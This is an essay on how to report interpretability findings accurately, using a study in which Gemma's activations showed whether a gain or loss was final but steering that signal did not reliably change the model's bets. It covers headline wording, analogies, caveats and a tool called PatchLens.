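In a study of Gemma, Walsh and Barkett could usually tell from the model's activations whether a described gain or loss was final or still open. Pushing the activations along the direction that distinguished the two did not reliably change the model's bets. A headline could easily misreport this result, either by implying that the signal controls the bets or by dismissing it as uninformative.

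A headline might read "Scientists find the part of AI that makes it gamble". "Makes" implies a causal effect, which the experiment tested for and did not find. "The part" suggests a single component, but the signal is a direction across many activations. "AI" extends a result from one small model to all models.

A signal can carry information even if no one has shown that it affects bets, so a headline such as "AI's gambling signal means nothing" would be misleading. A failed attempt to change the bets by pushing on the signal is also too narrow a test to prove that the model ignores it. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, recommends judging interpretability "claim by claim" instead of dismissing whole areas. Here, there is good support for the claim that we can read the signal, but not for the claim that it controls betting.

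An accurate version depends on what the reader has to decide.

| Reader | Accurate wording |
|---|---|
| Journalist | Researchers can read from an AI model whether a win or loss is final, but pushing that signal did not reliably change its bets. |
| Official choosing a monitoring rule | In one small model, this signal usually shows which of two similar descriptions involves a final gain or loss. The study did not measure false alarms in real conversations or establish that the signal predicts risky bets. It does not yet support a monitoring rule. |
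| Product manager | Adding this signal at one layer did not reliably make the model bet more or less. Do not offer it as a risk setting. Judge any other method by its effect on the bets. |

The journalist's version uses "can read" instead of "find the part" and "an AI model" instead of "AI". The headline includes the failed push because that failure is half of the finding. "Did not reliably change" describes what happened, whereas "does not affect" would rule out effects the researchers could have missed. The next sentence of the article should say that the researchers tested only one small model and one way of changing it.

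The official's version uses the phrase "which of two similar descriptions" because the study's main accuracy figure, 91%, comes from matched pairs. A monitor, however, checks one conversation at a time and needs a threshold for raising an alarm. Suppose the scores for three pairs are 1 and 2, 5 and 6, and 9 and 10, and the final outcome has the higher score each time. Comparing scores within each pair identifies the final outcome all three times, but no threshold classifies more than four of the six descriptions correctly. A threshold of 5.5 misses the final outcome that scored 2 and wrongly flags the open one that scored 9.

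The official also needs to know what the signal responds to. Walsh and Barkett say it may track a broad difference between open and closed situations. If so, it could be strong whenever a text describes something as finished, such as a project or an expense claim. Even a perfect detector of final outcomes would not necessarily detect risky betting, which is presumably what such a rule would target.

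The product manager's version leaves out the reading accuracy, because a reader who wants to change the bets could mistake 91% for the chance that a setting will work. It could add a warning about side effects. At a push of −50, 222 of the 648 answers did not consist of exactly the two numbers requested in the prompt, and Walsh and Barkett attribute some of these failures to steering.

A product could also combine the two uses by steering only when a probe flags a problem. Sadeghi and Becker tried this with factual questions, steering models to say "I don't know" more often. Without the probe, steering raised such answers by 18 to 44 percentage points where the model's wrong answers had varied between attempts, but by only 2 to 5 points where it had repeated the same wrong answer. Steering only on flagged questions protected correct answers, but the combination passed the researchers' test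 in only one of three models. A manager would need to test the combination as well as its parts.

### How to use an analogy

With the accurate wording in place, a writer can add an analogy in four steps.

1. State the finding plainly, including what the researchers changed and what the model then did.
2. Say which parts of the familiar thing correspond to which parts of the model.
3. Name the false conclusion that would do the most harm, and say why it does not follow.
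4. If the analogy fails on a point the reader needs, use a second one for that point.

For the Gemma study, the result might look like this:

Researchers can usually tell from an AI model's internal activity whether a win or loss is final, but changing that signal did not reliably change the model's bets. Reading the signal is like reading a car's speedometer from the passenger seat, where the driver is the computation that chooses the bet. The passenger can't tell from the needle whether the driver ever looks at it, and being able to read the signal doesn't mean that it sets the bet. The signal is also wrong more often than a speedometer, so anyone using it as a warning should check what set it off.

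The first step has some indirect experimental support. Readers notice differences between causal wordings, and health news stories usually kept the press office's main claim but dropped its caveat. A plain statement of the finding is therefore more likely to reach readers than a correction further down. The studies did not test whether the statement should come before or after an analogy, so the order is a matter of judgement.

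The second step follows from Gentner's theory and the experiments on electric circuits, which suggest that people reason from the parts and relations an analogy gives them. The circuit experiments did not test whether listing the correspondences prevents mistakes.

There is better evidence that readers need the third step. *Causal theory error in college students' understanding of science studies* describes a general tendency to infer a cause when events occur together, and argues that communicators should not leave readers to correct this themselves. Lincroft and colleagues cite research on AI tools that highlight parts of an input, in which users assumed that the model relied on the highlighted parts when it did not. In Hill and colleagues' experiment, giving students another explanation lowered their confidence in a cause, at least in the first survey. The example therefore mentions a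 driver who may never look at the needle, rather than only warning against assuming causation. Limiting the step to one false conclusion reflects a judgement that readers are more likely to remember one correction than five.

The fourth step comes from Spiro and colleagues, who based it on discussions with medical students, not on a controlled comparison. One drawback is that a second analogy gives readers another set of correspondences to learn and possibly misapply, so it is worth adding only if the first doesn't cover what the reader needs.

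Writers can test an analogy by asking someone outside the field, "If the researchers removed this signal, would the model bet differently?" For the Gemma study, the right answer is "we don't know," because Walsh and Barkett added the direction but never removed it. A confident yes or no probably means the analogy suggested something the experiment didn't show.

### Do caveats lose the audience?

Evidence from health news suggests that this much care will not lose readers, though press officers and journalists may object that it will. The experiments by Bott and colleagues found that caveats did not make stories less interesting, and the randomised trial by Adams and colleagues found no significant loss of news coverage. In an earlier observational study, *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, 63% of press releases with a caveat about causes led to news,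 compared with 47% of those without one. The caveats may not have caused this difference, and caveats about advice showed no such advantage. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* also found no evidence that exaggerated press releases were more likely to attract coverage.

The objection is more convincing as a complaint about clutter. *NLP Meets the World* (Wilson, 2025) reports that other researchers have observed that describing explainable AI with performance figures alienates the public. A journalist could leave out the 91% and still report that pushing the signal did not reliably change the bets.

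The position of a caveat also matters. The press officers interviewed for *UK science press officers, professional vision and the generation of expectations* cared that a caveat was present but not necessarily where it appeared, even though journalists doubt that people read whole articles. Many of the readers who need a caveat will therefore miss it if it is in the final paragraph.

Caveats may be even more necessary for AI than for health. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Caveats about causality in medical studies linked to more accurate news coverage* gives the invented headline "Vodka causes sexually transmitted infections". Most readers would realise that vodka affects behaviour rather than infecting people directly. Few know enough about a model's activations to correct a headline like "Scientists find the part of AI that makes it gamble" in the same way.

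### Should researchers drop analogies altogether?

Other critics would rather replace loaded language than qualify it. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) offers a "translation manual" for researchers who talk to journalists and policymakers. It replaces "affective AI", for example, with "sentiment-conditioned response templates". The paper argues that familiar words lead people to see human qualities in a system, and that describing the computation directly avoids this. The manual is meant as guidance, not a fixed vocabulary.

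That is good advice when an ordinary literal phrase is available. For example, "The signal was strong before the model refused" is better than "the model felt uneasy". But many literal phrases mean little to their intended readers, and a translation can add a claim. The manual replaces "superintelligence" with "speculative (non-existent) scaling trajectory", which also makes a claim about how AI will develop.

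Interpretability researchers could hardly follow a complete ban on metaphors, since "probe", "steering" and "lens" are all metaphors. Readers given no analogy may supply a worse one themselves, such as a mind with thoughts and intentions. Donnelly and McDaniel observed that analogies help people draw inferences, and a ban would give up that benefit. For conversations with the public, Wilson recommends the compromise of pointing out that a phrase is a metaphor, acknowledging that it is a natural one, and explaining the technology's actual limits.

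If there is time, a researcher can show the experiment instead of using an analogy. Lincroft and colleagues built PatchLens, a browser-based tool that displays a model's activations as the words they come closest to. In one demonstration, the model completes a sentence about the location of the Colosseum with "Rome". The user then drags an activation from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower into the Colosseum sentence, and the answer changes to "Paris". This lets people see the difference between reading an activation and changing it.

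Before designing PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop in which 13 philosophy graduate students with no background in machine learning research used a method that only reads activations. Several asked, unprompted, for a way to test whether the model uses what the method reveals. A later study with 61 non-experts could not establish whether PatchLens taught people more than an existing interactive explanation of how language models are built. PatchLens did encourage people to experiment. Of its 32 users, 21 wrote their own prompts, compared with one of the 29 people given the other explanation.
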